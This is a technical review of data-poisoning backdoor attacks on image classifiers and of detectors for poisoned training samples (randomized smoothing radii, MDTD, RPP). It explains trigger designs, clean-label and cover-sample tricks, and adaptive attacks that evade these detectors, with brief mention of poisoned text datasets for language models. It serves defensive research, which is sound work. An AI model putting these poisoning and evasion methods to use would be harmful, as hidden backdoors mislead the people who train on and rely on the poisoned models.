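# Detecting poisoned training samples with certified-radius and data-cleansing methods

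## How poisoned samples plant a backdoor and how detectors are scored

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden rule that the model learned from tampered training data. If an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs a class that the attacker chose in advance, called the target class. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing doesn't expose the backdoor. The attacker plants the rule through poisoned samples, which are training examples altered or inserted for this purpose. Poisoned-sample detection is the attempt to find and remove those samples before training the model that will be deployed.

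Most of the research concerns image classifiers, models that sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. Text models can be attacked in the same way. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes a user who unknowingly downloads a poisoned text dataset and trains on it. But most of the field's measurements come from small pictures of birds, trucks and traffic signs, and they may not hold for text.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

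Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that much training data comes from anonymous and unverified sources on the web. An outsider can post corrupted examples there and wait for a scraper to collect them.

The usual attacker is one such contributor. In *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker can change some of the images they contribute, and the labels too if the attack requires it, but has no control over the model or its training. The defender holds the whole dataset and runs the training, but doesn't know whether any samples are poisoned, how many there are, what the trigger looks like or which class it targets. Many detectors also assume a clean reference set, a small collection of samples that the defender trusts.

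Papers differ on how much they assume the attacker knows. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assume an attacker who has seen neither the model nor anyone else's training data. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, assume one who knows the user's network architecture and training algorithm. Yang and colleagues consider only attacks with a single target class, and Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, explicitly exclude attacks with several triggers or several targets, so good results in either paper don't show how well its method handles the attacks it leaves out.

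### One attack from start to finish

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) started this line of work with an attack on traffic-sign recognition. Gu and colleagues took a dataset of 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes (stop, speed limit and warning). They copied some of the stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the bottom of the sign in each copy, and changed the copies' labels to "speed limit". Then they trained a standard sign-recognition network on the original and altered images together.

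The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the yellow square as speed-limit signs. When the researchers stuck a Post-it on a real stop sign near their office, the network labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. On clean images its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network without the backdoor, so a user who checked only the average would have accepted it. Checking each class might have raised suspicion, because accuracy on speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 82.9%.

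Goldblum and colleagues explain that the attack works because nothing in a picture of a stop sign supports the label "speed limit" except the square. The square is also much easier to learn than the shape and lettering of a sign under varying light, so the network learns to rely on it. In the last convolutional layer, the final stage of image processing before the network picks a class, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present.

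In that experiment the attacker ran the training, which gave them more control than a data contributor has. Chen and colleagues showed in the same year that the attacker doesn't need that control. They added 57 images of faces wearing a particular pair of purple sunglasses to a face-recognition training set of around 600,000 images, and the trained model identified more than 90% of people wearing those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen.

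Tran and colleagues show more clearly how the number of poisoned samples affects a backdoor's success rate. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes of 5,000 each. In one attack they added 500 pictures of aeroplanes, each with a single grey pixel near the bottom right and the label "bird". The trained network classified 89.8% of aeroplanes with that pixel as birds, while its accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 92.3%, about the same as a clean network's. With 250 poisoned aeroplanes, the backdoor worked 74.2% of the time.

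The poisoning rate is the share of the whole training set that is poisoned. For the sunglasses backdoor, it was about one in ten thousand. But the dataset held 1,283 people with an average of roughly 470 images each, so the 57 poisoned images would make up about a tenth of an average-sized class. The share within the target class is often more informative than the overall rate, so it helps to check which of the two a paper reports.

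### Kinds of trigger

Later attackers mostly tried to make the trigger harder to see or harder to isolate.

- A patch replaces a few pixels with a fixed shape. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, give the textbook version: a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the lower right corner.
- A blended trigger is a second picture that the attacker mixes faintly into the whole image. Chen and colleagues compute αk + (1 − α)x, where x is the original image, k is the trigger picture (Hello Kitty, in one case) and α sets how strongly it shows.
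- A warping trigger adds nothing. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, bend each image slightly along one fixed, smooth pattern of displacements, which people are bad at noticing.
- A sample-specific trigger differs from image to image. Li and colleagues use a neural network to hide a short text string in each picture as faint noise, so no two poisoned images carry the same pattern.
- A frequency-domain trigger relies on the fact that an image is also a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies, as *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) explains. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, alter one middle and one high frequency in each block of the image, which spreads a nearly invisible change over the whole picture.

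The attacker also chooses whether to change the labels of poisoned samples, and this choice is partly independent of what the trigger looks like. The stop-sign attack is a dirty-label attack because the attacker changes these labels; *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) still treats this as the main setting. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct, so a person checking labels finds nothing wrong. The attack in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019), usually known as SIG, does this with faint sinusoidal stripes. Because the model can classify these images correctly from their natural content, it is less likely to learn the trigger, so some clean-label attacks distort the images first to make that content harder to learn.

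Some attacks also add cover samples, which carry the trigger but keep their correct label. The trigger then no longer always appears with the target class, which makes the poisoned samples harder to separate from the rest. Nguyen and Tran, whose trigger is an image warp, use a similar method, adding two randomly warped, correctly labelled images for every poisoned one. Without these images, their networks learned pixel-level artefacts instead of the warp, and an existing defence easily identified the networks as backdoored. Nguyen and Tran assume the attacker controls training, but Yang and colleagues run the same attack by poisoning only the data, with 5% poisoned samples and 10% cover samples.

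### Four tasks that share a name

"Backdoor defence" can mean at least four different tasks. This report covers only one, finding poisoned training samples, in which the defender takes a dataset and produces a list of suspicious samples.

Deciding whether a finished model has a backdoor is a separate task, and the defender may have to do it without seeing the training data. Goldblum and colleagues describe an early method, Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest change that pushes images into each class and treats an unusually small change for one class as a sign of a backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) sets the same task for language models. It includes roughly 800 backdoored models and tests whether a defence can recover the planted trigger.

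A defender may instead try to catch triggered inputs at test time. STRIP, another early method, overlays other images on each incoming one and flags it if the model's prediction hardly changes. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) presents a defence that detects and removes triggers using only queries to the model.

A training method can limit the effect of poisoned samples without finding them. Deep Partition Aggregation splits the training set into separate parts, trains one classifier on each and takes a majority vote, so a few poisoned samples can corrupt only a few votes.

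These tasks are easy to confuse because they share some of the same ideas. For example, testing how well a prediction holds up under disturbance works on both training samples and incoming inputs. "Certified" can also refer to different guarantees. Lin and colleagues distinguish their RPP, a certified detector of poisoned samples, from an earlier method named CBD, which certifies the detection of backdoored models. A guarantee about whether a model is compromised doesn't identify which training images to delete.

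### Train, score, remove, retrain

Most poisoned-sample detectors follow the same procedure. The defender trains a preliminary model on the suspect dataset, only to inspect the data, and uses that model to score every training sample. The defender then sets a threshold, removes the samples on the wrong side of it and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. Lin and colleagues call this kind of defence "prior-training", which is a little misleading because it comes before the final training but after a preliminary one.

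Detectors differ mainly in how they score samples. Tran and colleagues measure how far a sample's internal features in the preliminary model lie from its class average, along the direction in which that class varies most. Lin and colleagues add random noise to a sample and measure how much the predicted probabilities change. In their method, a low score is suspicious because a strong trigger keeps the prediction stable.

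These detectors work only if the preliminary model has learned the backdoor, because a trigger the model hasn't learned leaves little trace in its features or predictions. If the data are poisoned, the defender therefore needs to train a backdoored model on purpose. Lin and colleagues assume that a brief training run on poisoned data is enough for the model to learn the trigger.

Setting the threshold is hard. Tran and colleagues ask the defender for an upper bound on the number of poisoned samples, then remove 1.5 times that many from every class. With a bound of 500 on CIFAR-10, that means discarding 7,500 images, at least 7,000 of them clean. The method also removes this many images whether or not its score works. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports a test of the method on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The threshold was loose enough to flag 135 images, and the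 defence was given the class to search, yet for most pairs of classes it caught none of the poisoned images.

The main alternative is to score the clean reference set and choose a threshold that would flag only a small, chosen share of these trusted samples. Lin and colleagues do this with conformal calibration, setting the threshold from the ranked scores of the clean samples to control the expected false-alarm rate.

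### Scoring the detector

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test inputs that a model assigns to the target class. A defender wants the retrained model to have a low ASR, but zero isn't always realistic. In one of the eight attacks that Tran and colleagues tabulate, a network trained only on clean data put 8% of the triggered images into the target class.

Two other rates describe the detector. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean samples it flags. People often misread these rates as the detector's precision, which is the share of flagged samples that are poisoned.

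Suppose a detector performs well, with a TPR of 98% and an FPR of 2%, close to the averages of 99.71% and 1.96% that Yang and colleagues report for their own detector on CIFAR-10. In a dataset of 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, it would flag 490 of the poisoned images and 990 of the 49,500 clean ones. About one in three of its 1,480 flags would be correct.

Precision depends heavily on how much poison there is to find. With the same TPR and FPR:

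| Poisoned images in 50,000 | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |
| 50 | 49 | 999 | 5% |
| 500 | 490 | 990 | 33% |
| 2,500 | 2,450 | 950 | 72% |

Whether one in three is good enough depends on what happens to the flagged images. If the defender just deletes them, losing 990 of 49,500 clean images is probably tolerable. But one in three is far too low to justify accusing a contributor because an image was flagged. The ten poisoned images that were missed also matter. The TPR doesn't show whether ten are enough to keep the backdoor working, so the better papers report the ASR again after retraining.

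It also matters which classes the false alarms fall in. Spread evenly over ten classes, 990 deletions remove about 2% of each class's images. But some detectors first pick out suspicious classes and flag samples only there. Yang and colleagues' detector works this way, with the advantage that it removed nothing from datasets that contained no poison. In their case study of a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, however, it flagged only the attacked class as suspicious, and its average FPR for that attack is 2.44%. If that rate counts every clean image in the dataset, the detector wrongly flagged about 1,200 of the attacked class's 4,500 clean images, or more than a quarter.

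## Measuring a sample's distance from the decision boundary with a certified radius

A classifier's decision boundary is the set of inputs where its answer switches from one class to another. Several detectors rely on the idea that a triggered image lies further from this boundary than a clean one, and so needs a larger change to alter the model's answer. To use this idea, a defender needs a way to measure the distance.

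For images, the usual measure of distance is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel value from black to white, or to shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps out of 255. Nobody can calculate the exact distance to the boundary for a large network. But Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed how to calculate a certified radius, a distance within which a noise-averaged version of the network provably keeps the same prediction.

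### How randomized smoothing produces a radius

The procedure for one image x goes as follows.

1. Make about 100 copies of x and add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Run the copies through the network and note the most common class.
2. Make a much larger batch of fresh noisy copies and count how often the network returns that class.
3. Turn the count into a lower bound p. With a chosen confidence, typically 99.9%, the true probability of getting that class under noise is at least p.
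4. If p is above one half, report the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, report nothing.

Φ⁻¹ converts a share of a normal distribution into a number of standard deviations. Half the distribution lies below its centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, and about 93.3% lies below 1.5 standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5. (The full formula also uses the probability of the runner-up class. The version above makes the cautious assumption that one rival class gets everything left over.)

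The formula follows from treating the noisy copies as a cloud centred on x that moves with it. The defender knows only that at least a share p of the cloud falls in the winning class, so the proof must cover the least favourable boundary that fits this fact. Cohen and colleagues show that this boundary is flat, perpendicular to the movement, and σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. If x moves less than that distance, more than half of the cloud stays in the winning class and the majority vote doesn't change. They also prove that no larger radius can be certified from the same information. The proof doesn't depend on the network's architecture or training.

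If a defender draws 100 noisy copies and the network gives all of them the same class, the defender still can't assume p is 1, because a longer run might have turned up a few disagreements. For n unanimous draws with a permitted error rate α, the lower bound on p is α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence, this is 0.001^(1/100), or about 0.933. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75.

That is also the largest radius 100 draws can give at this noise level, however far away the boundary is. Using 100,000 draws increases the maximum only to about 1.9.

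The certified radius applies to the noise-averaged classifier, whose prediction may differ from the network's. It is a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary, so a small radius doesn't prove that the boundary is close. The guarantee covers only the prediction and doesn't establish whether the image contains a trigger.

The certified radius also depends on how the network was trained. A network trained only on noise-free images often misclassifies noisy ones, so Cohen and colleagues train theirs on noisy images. A defender who skips this step will find small radii for many ordinary samples.

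### Why a trigger could enlarge the radius

A backdoored network relies on the trigger more than on the rest of the image, as in the stop-sign attack. Lin and colleagues add that attackers design triggers to survive mild noise or blurring, whereas the natural features of a clean image have not been strengthened this way.

The backdoor may also push clean images closer to the boundary. In *Model X-ray*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took three clean images at a time, classified a grid of points on the plane through them and coloured each point by class. In backdoored models, the regions around the clean images had shrunk, and the target class filled much of the surrounding area. They explain this as a shortcut through which a small change to a clean image can be enough to reach the target class. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*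 (2025) uses a similar effect to identify the class an attacker has targeted. Both methods inspect models and do not pick out individual samples.

In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove for a simplified kernel model that a triggered sample keeps its target label when perturbed. But their proof covers the limit where there are as many poisoned samples as clean ones. Their main experiments poison 5% of the data, so I put little weight on the theorem at realistic rates.

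### Radii of clean and triggered images

In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on five image datasets: CIFAR-10, the 100-class CIFAR-100, German traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and flowers (Flower102). They trained networks with six kinds of trigger and compared 200 clean with 200 triggered images in each setting. To save computing time, they used a heuristic version of the certified radius, so the figures below are estimates without the full guarantee.

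| Average radius | Clean | BadNets (white square) | Blend (Hello Kitty) | Nature (coffee mug) | Coloured square | Watermark | L2 (near-invisible) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.893 | 0.596 |
| GTSRB | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.499 | 0.239 |
| SVHN | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
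| Flower102 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.269 |

In 29 of the 30 comparisons, the triggered images have a larger average radius than the clean images, often by a large margin. The exception is the L2 trigger on traffic signs, where the average is 0.239 for triggered images and 0.308 for clean ones. Noise might drown out this trigger because it is a faint pattern, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same kind of trigger reaches 0.893 on house numbers.

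Two groups with different average radii can also overlap a lot. The radii of the clean traffic signs have a standard deviation of 0.326, which is larger than their mean, so some of them must be well above the average for watermarked signs (0.499). A threshold that caught most of the watermarked signs would also catch a fair number of clean ones.

The highest average radius in the table, 0.893, appears seven times, across four datasets and four triggers, with a standard deviation of at most 0.001. This looks like the upper limit set by finite sampling, reached when every noisy copy gets the same class. For example, with σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence, the radius would be 0.89 if about 180 noisy copies all got the same class. If this inference is right, the table can't show which of these triggers lies furthest from the boundary.

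The radii of clean samples on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 may be very small partly because the networks were trained without noise. If so, training the preliminary model on noisy images would probably narrow the gap.

### Replacing the radius with an adversarial perturbation

Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took Cohen and colleagues 15 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, certifying a training set of 50,000 images would take almost nine days. Rajabi and colleagues therefore use the radius only to motivate their detector, MDTD, which looks for the smallest deliberate change that makes the network switch class. They try three ways of finding this change.

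- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out which direction of change in each pixel value would most increase the network's error, and moves all of them that way in one step.
- Iterative FGSM takes many small steps and recalculates the direction each time.
- HopSkipJump needs only the network's predicted labels. It starts from an image that the network already puts in another class and works back along the boundary towards the original.

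If a change to a sample flips its predicted label, the network's decision boundary is no further away than the size of that change. Methods that search for such changes therefore give an upper limit on the distance, whereas smoothing gives a lower limit (for the noise-averaged classifier). The upper limit can be loose. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that the standard, untargeted form of HopSkipJump missed the best distance for more than half of samples, and that the result depends heavily on the random starting image.

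MDTD measures these distances for a few hundred trusted clean samples and flags any input whose distance falls too far outside their range. Rajabi and colleagues score it with what they call F1, the harmonic mean of the TPR and (1 − FPR). The more common F1 score uses precision in place of (1 − FPR). With iterative FGSM, the scores were:

| F1 | BadNets | Blend | Nature | Coloured square | Watermark | L2 |
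|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| GTSRB | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| SVHN | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Flower102 | 0.08 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

MDTD failed worst on flowers with a white-square trigger, where it flagged only 4.4% of the triggered images but 13.2% of the clean ones. Rajabi and colleagues point out that the dataset contains white flowers, against which a white square is hard to distinguish. For flowers with the L2 trigger, Iterative FGSM detected 58.9% of the triggered images, but HopSkipJump detected 1.3%, for an F1 of 0.03. On traffic signs with the same trigger, HopSkipJump detected 6.7%.

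On CIFAR-10, the white square had a far larger certified radius than the Hello Kitty blend (0.875 against 0.308), yet iterative FGSM caught only 70.9% of the images with the square, compared with 97.2% of the blended ones. Random noise and a deliberate attack evidently measure different things. One plausible reason is that an attack can aim at the few pixels of the square, while noise hits them only by chance. A large radius in the first table therefore doesn't guarantee that the FGSM distance, which takes less compute, will detect the poisoned images.

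Other researchers have found the same general pattern with deliberate attacks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work in which an attack needed substantially more steps to flip the label of a backdoored image than that of a clean one. The attack often returned the backdoored image to its original, correct class.

MDTD also did well against other detectors, but some of those comparisons are weak. The spectral method of Tran and colleagues scored only about 0.3. In the BadNets test on CIFAR-10, it flagged 79% of the triggered images and 71% of the clean ones. Both rates may simply reflect its removal rule, which flags 1.5 times as many images as carry a trigger, or three quarters of all images if half are triggered. STRIP is a fairer comparison because, like MDTD, it was designed for incoming inputs. It scored between 0.81 and 0.84 on CIFAR-10, below MDTD for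 every trigger except the white square.

False alarms are a bigger problem for cleaning a dataset than the F1 scores suggest. On CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM wrongly flagged 13% to 17% of clean images. The white-square result was a TPR of 70.9% and an FPR of 16.6%. At those rates, in a dataset of 50,000 images with 500 poisoned, MDTD would flag about 355 poisoned images and 8,200 clean ones, so roughly one flag in 24 would be right.

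The method can also be used on data other than images. Iterative FGSM scored between 0.91 and 1 on four datasets of graphs, such as molecules and research collaborations, and about 0.8 on spoken commands.

### Attackers who know the method

Rajabi and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat MDTD. In one, the attacker controls training and makes the network classify clean images correctly even after adversarial changes, which moves those images away from the decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, a strong version cut MDTD's F1 score to between 0.42 and 0.85, but it also cut accuracy on clean images to 40% or less, which a user would surely notice. The audio results are less reassuring because the same approach weakened detection of one of the two triggers with only a marginal loss of accuracy.

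The other attack brings triggered images closer to the boundary by giving some of them their correct label. When half of the triggered images had their correct label, the F1 for the white square on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.16. The ASR was still 71%, and accuracy on clean images was 80%. Rajabi and colleagues call such attacks impractical because the ASR drops, but many attackers would accept a 71% ASR for a backdoor that goes almost undetected. For the other five triggers, the F1 stayed between 0.69 and 0.93.

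This second attack matters more for poisoned datasets because it needs no control over training. An ordinary data contributor can supply the correctly labelled triggered images, which serve as cover samples.

### When the samples were used for training

Rajabi and colleagues built MDTD to screen inputs to a model that has already been trained. In dataset cleaning, the preliminary model has been trained on the same samples it is used to inspect, which changes their distances from the decision boundary.

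The evidence comes from research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) treats a large distance from the boundary as a sign that the record was in the training data. *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (2020) reports that, for one CIFAR-10 network, the average certified radius was 0.181 for training images and 0.091 for unseen ones, while the average HopSkipJump distances were 1.08 and 0.11. The difference tends to grow as a network overfits, or memorises its training data. In another CIFAR-10 network, the average certified radii were almost equal, at 0.1036 for training images and 0.1032 for unseen ones.

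A clean sample can lie far from the decision boundary merely because the model trained on it. If the defender sets the threshold using trusted clean samples that the model has never seen, many clean training samples may exceed it and be wrongly flagged as poisoned. To avoid this, the defender could include the trusted samples in the preliminary training, or split the dataset, train on one part and score the other. Splitting would require both parts to contain enough poison for the model to learn the trigger.

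Memorisation could also narrow the gap between the radii of clean and poisoned samples. Poisoned samples may already be at the sampling ceiling, so if training raises the radii of clean samples towards it, the two groups become harder to separate. Stopping the preliminary training early should help, as long as the model has learned the trigger by then.

Some detectors built for incoming inputs can also filter training data. *IBD-PSC* (2024) describes one such detector, whose designers trained a model on a dataset and then used the detector to filter that dataset. It caught all the poisoned samples with a false positive rate close to zero, and in three attacks on CIFAR-10 the retrained models had an attack success rate below 0.5%. But the detector works by scaling the model's parameters, so these results don't show that boundary distance would work equally well on training data.

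The closest work on distance since 2024 is by Pu and colleagues, who test how training samples respond to an adversarial change of limited size. They replace a random patch of each image with an adversarial pattern and measure how much the predicted probabilities shift. On CIFAR-10, with 5% of the data poisoned by a white square or a Hello Kitty blend, predictions for most poisoned samples were stable, but so were predictions for some clean ones.

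Because of this overlap, Pu and colleagues use the score only to find the least stable samples, which are very likely clean. They make the model unlearn these samples while it keeps training on the rest. After several rounds the model has learned the backdoor but does badly on everything else, so any sample it misclassifies is probably clean. A new model trained on those samples had an average ASR of 0.53% across five attacks on CIFAR-10, while accuracy fell from 87.1% to 85.1%. On Imagenette, a much smaller dataset of larger pictures, the ASR fell to zero but accuracy dropped from 94.1% to 70.2%. These figures are for the whole procedure, so they don't show how many poisoned samples the stability score would catch by itself.

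## Detecting samples whose predictions barely change under noise

Searching for the decision boundary is slow, and the result depends heavily on the search method. A faster test measures only how much the predicted probabilities change under random noise, without estimating the distance to the boundary. The main example is Randomized Probability Perturbation (RPP), by Lin and colleagues, which flags samples as suspicious if their probabilities barely change.

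### How RPP scores a sample

For an image x, an image classifier outputs one probability for each class. RPP compares these probabilities with the ones for a noisy copy, x + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value. It finds the class whose probability changed most and keeps the size of that change. The score is the average over J noisy copies:

score(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ maxₖ |pₖ(x) − pₖ(x + εⱼ)|

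Here j runs over the noisy copies and k over the classes, and the score always lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a model assigns "bird" a probability of 0.90 for a clean picture of a bird. In three noisy copies, that probability falls to 0.50, 0.70 and 0.30, and no other class's probability changes by more. The changes are 0.40, 0.20 and 0.60, so the score is 0.40. For a poisoned picture with a strong trigger, the changes might be 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02, for a score of 0.02.

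The certified radius uses only the winning class of each noisy copy, so it takes hundreds of copies to distinguish a very stable prediction from a fairly stable one. Probabilities carry more information per copy, and Lin and colleagues found that three copies were enough.

The score doesn't show why a prediction is stable. A clean picture may score low because it is an unusually easy example of its class, or because the model was unsure from the start and the probabilities couldn't fall as far.

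### From scores to flags

The algorithm has four steps.

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect dataset.
2. Use it to score n trusted clean samples.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position α(n + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The defender chooses α, roughly the share of clean samples they are willing to lose.
4. Score every sample in the suspect dataset and flag those at or below the threshold.

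Lin and colleagues mostly use n = 100 clean samples and α = 0.05. This makes α(n + 1) equal to 5.05, which rounds up to 6, so the threshold is the sixth-smallest clean score. The score of a new clean sample from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 positions among the 100 existing scores. The sample is flagged in six of those positions, so the expected FPR is 6/101, or 5.9%. The defender needs no poisoned examples to set this threshold.

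The noise level, σ, is harder to choose. In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues set it to 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and for two subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 0.6 for house numbers (SVHN) and 0.1 for handwritten digits (MNIST). A σ of 1.0 equals the whole range from black to white, so little of the original picture would remain recognisable.

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tune σ on poisoned samples, but precise tuning doesn't seem necessary. On the four datasets other than MNIST, the TPR and FPR varied by less than 20% for σ between 0.2 and 1.2.

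The method also takes little compute. On one A100, a data-centre graphics card, the preliminary model for balanced CIFAR-10 took 9.6 minutes to train. Scoring took 0.016 seconds per image, or 13.5 minutes for all 50,000. Certifying a radius for each image would take days, at least on older hardware. For larger images, training takes most of the time. It took 3.65 hours on a 50-class subset of Tiny ImageNet, while scoring the subset's 25,000 images took about 11 minutes.

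### Do triggers really resist noise?

RPP's own data only partly support this. Lin and colleagues trained a network on balanced CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch on 0.3% of the images, then added noise to triggered images.

| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 100% | 84.6% | 77.4% | 68.3% |

At σ = 1.0, the noise level used for detection, 77.4% of triggered images still receive the target class. If each noisy copy independently had that chance of keeping the class, all three copies would keep it for only 46% of poisoned samples. Yet RPP flagged 98.5% of BadNets samples on balanced CIFAR-10 at the same noise level.

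These results are compatible because the threshold is relative. On balanced SVHN it was about 0.5, meaning noise changed the predictions for nearly all clean images by more than that. A poisoned sample can then lose the target class completely in one of its three copies and still be flagged, because its score would be only about 0.33. A trigger therefore only has to survive noise better than the natural content of a clean image does.

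So RPP depends as much on clean predictions being fragile as on triggers being strong. Lin and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network on cropped and flipped images, without added noise. Training without noise is a drawback when computing certified radii, but it probably helps RPP. A defender who included noisy images in the preliminary training might weaken the detector without realising it.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) provide some evidence for this with *SCALE-UP*, a detector that normally multiplies pixel values instead of adding noise. They replaced the multiplication with random noise and measured the AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned sample looks more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). On CIFAR-10, the AUROC was 0.94 for a BadNets patch but only 0.50 for the image warp (WaNet) and 0.42 for the hidden-text trigger (ISSBA). By contrast, Lin and colleagues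 report that RPP caught 93.7% of warped samples and 94.6% of hidden-text samples on balanced CIFAR-10, with a false positive rate below 8% for both.

The two tests differ. Guo and colleagues tested incoming images instead of training samples, and they checked whether the predicted label changed, not how far the probabilities moved. Most interestingly, they also trained the networks differently. They had noticed that warp and hidden-text attacks make CIFAR-10 networks unusually sensitive to noise, so for their ablation study they trained the backdoored networks to treat noisy images as a clean network would. If RPP's success with these triggers comes from that extra sensitivity, this training would have removed the signal. As far as the published results show, nobody has tested this directly.

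The noisy ASR may also overstate how well the trigger works under noise. A network that can no longer recognise an image still outputs a class, which may be the target whether or not a trigger is present. In the same experiment on a very imbalanced dataset, where the target was by far the largest class, the ASR at σ = 1.0 was 97.5%. Only a comparison with noisy images without the trigger would separate the trigger's effect from this default.

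### Results on naturally uneven data

Most of RPP's tests use datasets that the researchers thinned out to make some classes rare. To test it on naturally imbalanced data, Lin and colleagues took ten random classes from iNaturalist 2018, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are much more common than others. They used a vision transformer as the classifier, 100 clean samples, α = 0.05 and σ = 1.0.

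| Attack | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 87.1% | 12.8% |
| Blend | 82.2% | 17.2% |
| BadNets | 81.1% | 18.7% |
| ISSBA | 78.5% | 24.3% |
| SIG | 77.0% | 10.9% |
| Trojan | 74.8% | 15.6% |

(Trojan is a patch that the attacker optimises to activate chosen neurons strongly.)

Lin and colleagues call this performance comparable to their other results, which seems generous. RPP missed between an eighth and a quarter of the poisoned samples. In a set of 10,000 images with 100 poisoned, RPP would flag 87 poisoned images and about 1,270 clean ones at the WaNet rates, so roughly one flag in 16 would be correct. At the ISSBA rates, roughly one in 32 would be correct.

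False alarms are also two to four times as common as the 5.9% that the threshold is meant to allow. The 5.9% figure assumes that the trusted samples resemble the clean samples in the dataset. A different mix of species would violate that assumption, and so could training the preliminary model on the suspect images but not on the trusted ones. The published results don't show which of these caused the extra false alarms. Ten classes are a small part of iNaturalist, so it's hard to say how well RPP would work on the full collection.

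### Attackers who know the score

Lin and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test two attacks by data contributors who know how RPP works but cannot alter the training procedure or the trusted samples.

The first attacker weakens the trigger so that noise masks it more easily. Lin and colleagues limited the trigger's total size to less than 0.8, measured on the same distance scale as the certified radius. Weak triggers are hard for a network to learn. On balanced MNIST with 0.3% of the data poisoned, nine kinds of weak trigger achieved an ASR of only 14% to 36%. To raise the ASR above 90% on CIFAR-10, the attacker had to poison 10% of the data. RPP then flagged 99.7% of the poisoned samples in the balanced dataset, with an FPR of 15.9%. It flagged only 46.5% in the most uneven dataset, where the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

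Lin and colleagues argue that poisoning this much of the data is impractical for an attacker who wants to stay hidden. That is fair for a single contributor to a large dataset, since 10% of CIFAR-10 is as many images as a whole class. But 10% is also a standard poisoning rate in this field's experiments, so the poor result on uneven data should not be dismissed.

Of the images the second attacker contributes, 80% are ordinary poisoned samples. The other 20% carry the trigger plus Gaussian noise and keep their correct labels, which makes them a noisy kind of cover sample. From these, the network learns that a trigger under noise doesn't imply the target class, which undermines the property that RPP measures. The TPR fell to 90.0% with an FPR of 6.8% on balanced data, and to 59.7% with an FPR of 26.4% on the most uneven dataset.

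This attack is more worrying because it has so few drawbacks for the attacker. An obvious next step would be to raise the share of noisy cover samples above 20%. For one trigger, a 50% share nearly defeated the distance-based detector of Rajabi and colleagues. Lin and colleagues say that their two attacks are representative tests and don't establish robustness against every informed attacker.

### Other ways to disturb a prediction

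Several other detectors use the same logic as RPP but replace the noise with a different disturbance. Most were designed to screen inputs at test time, but they can also score training samples once a preliminary model exists.

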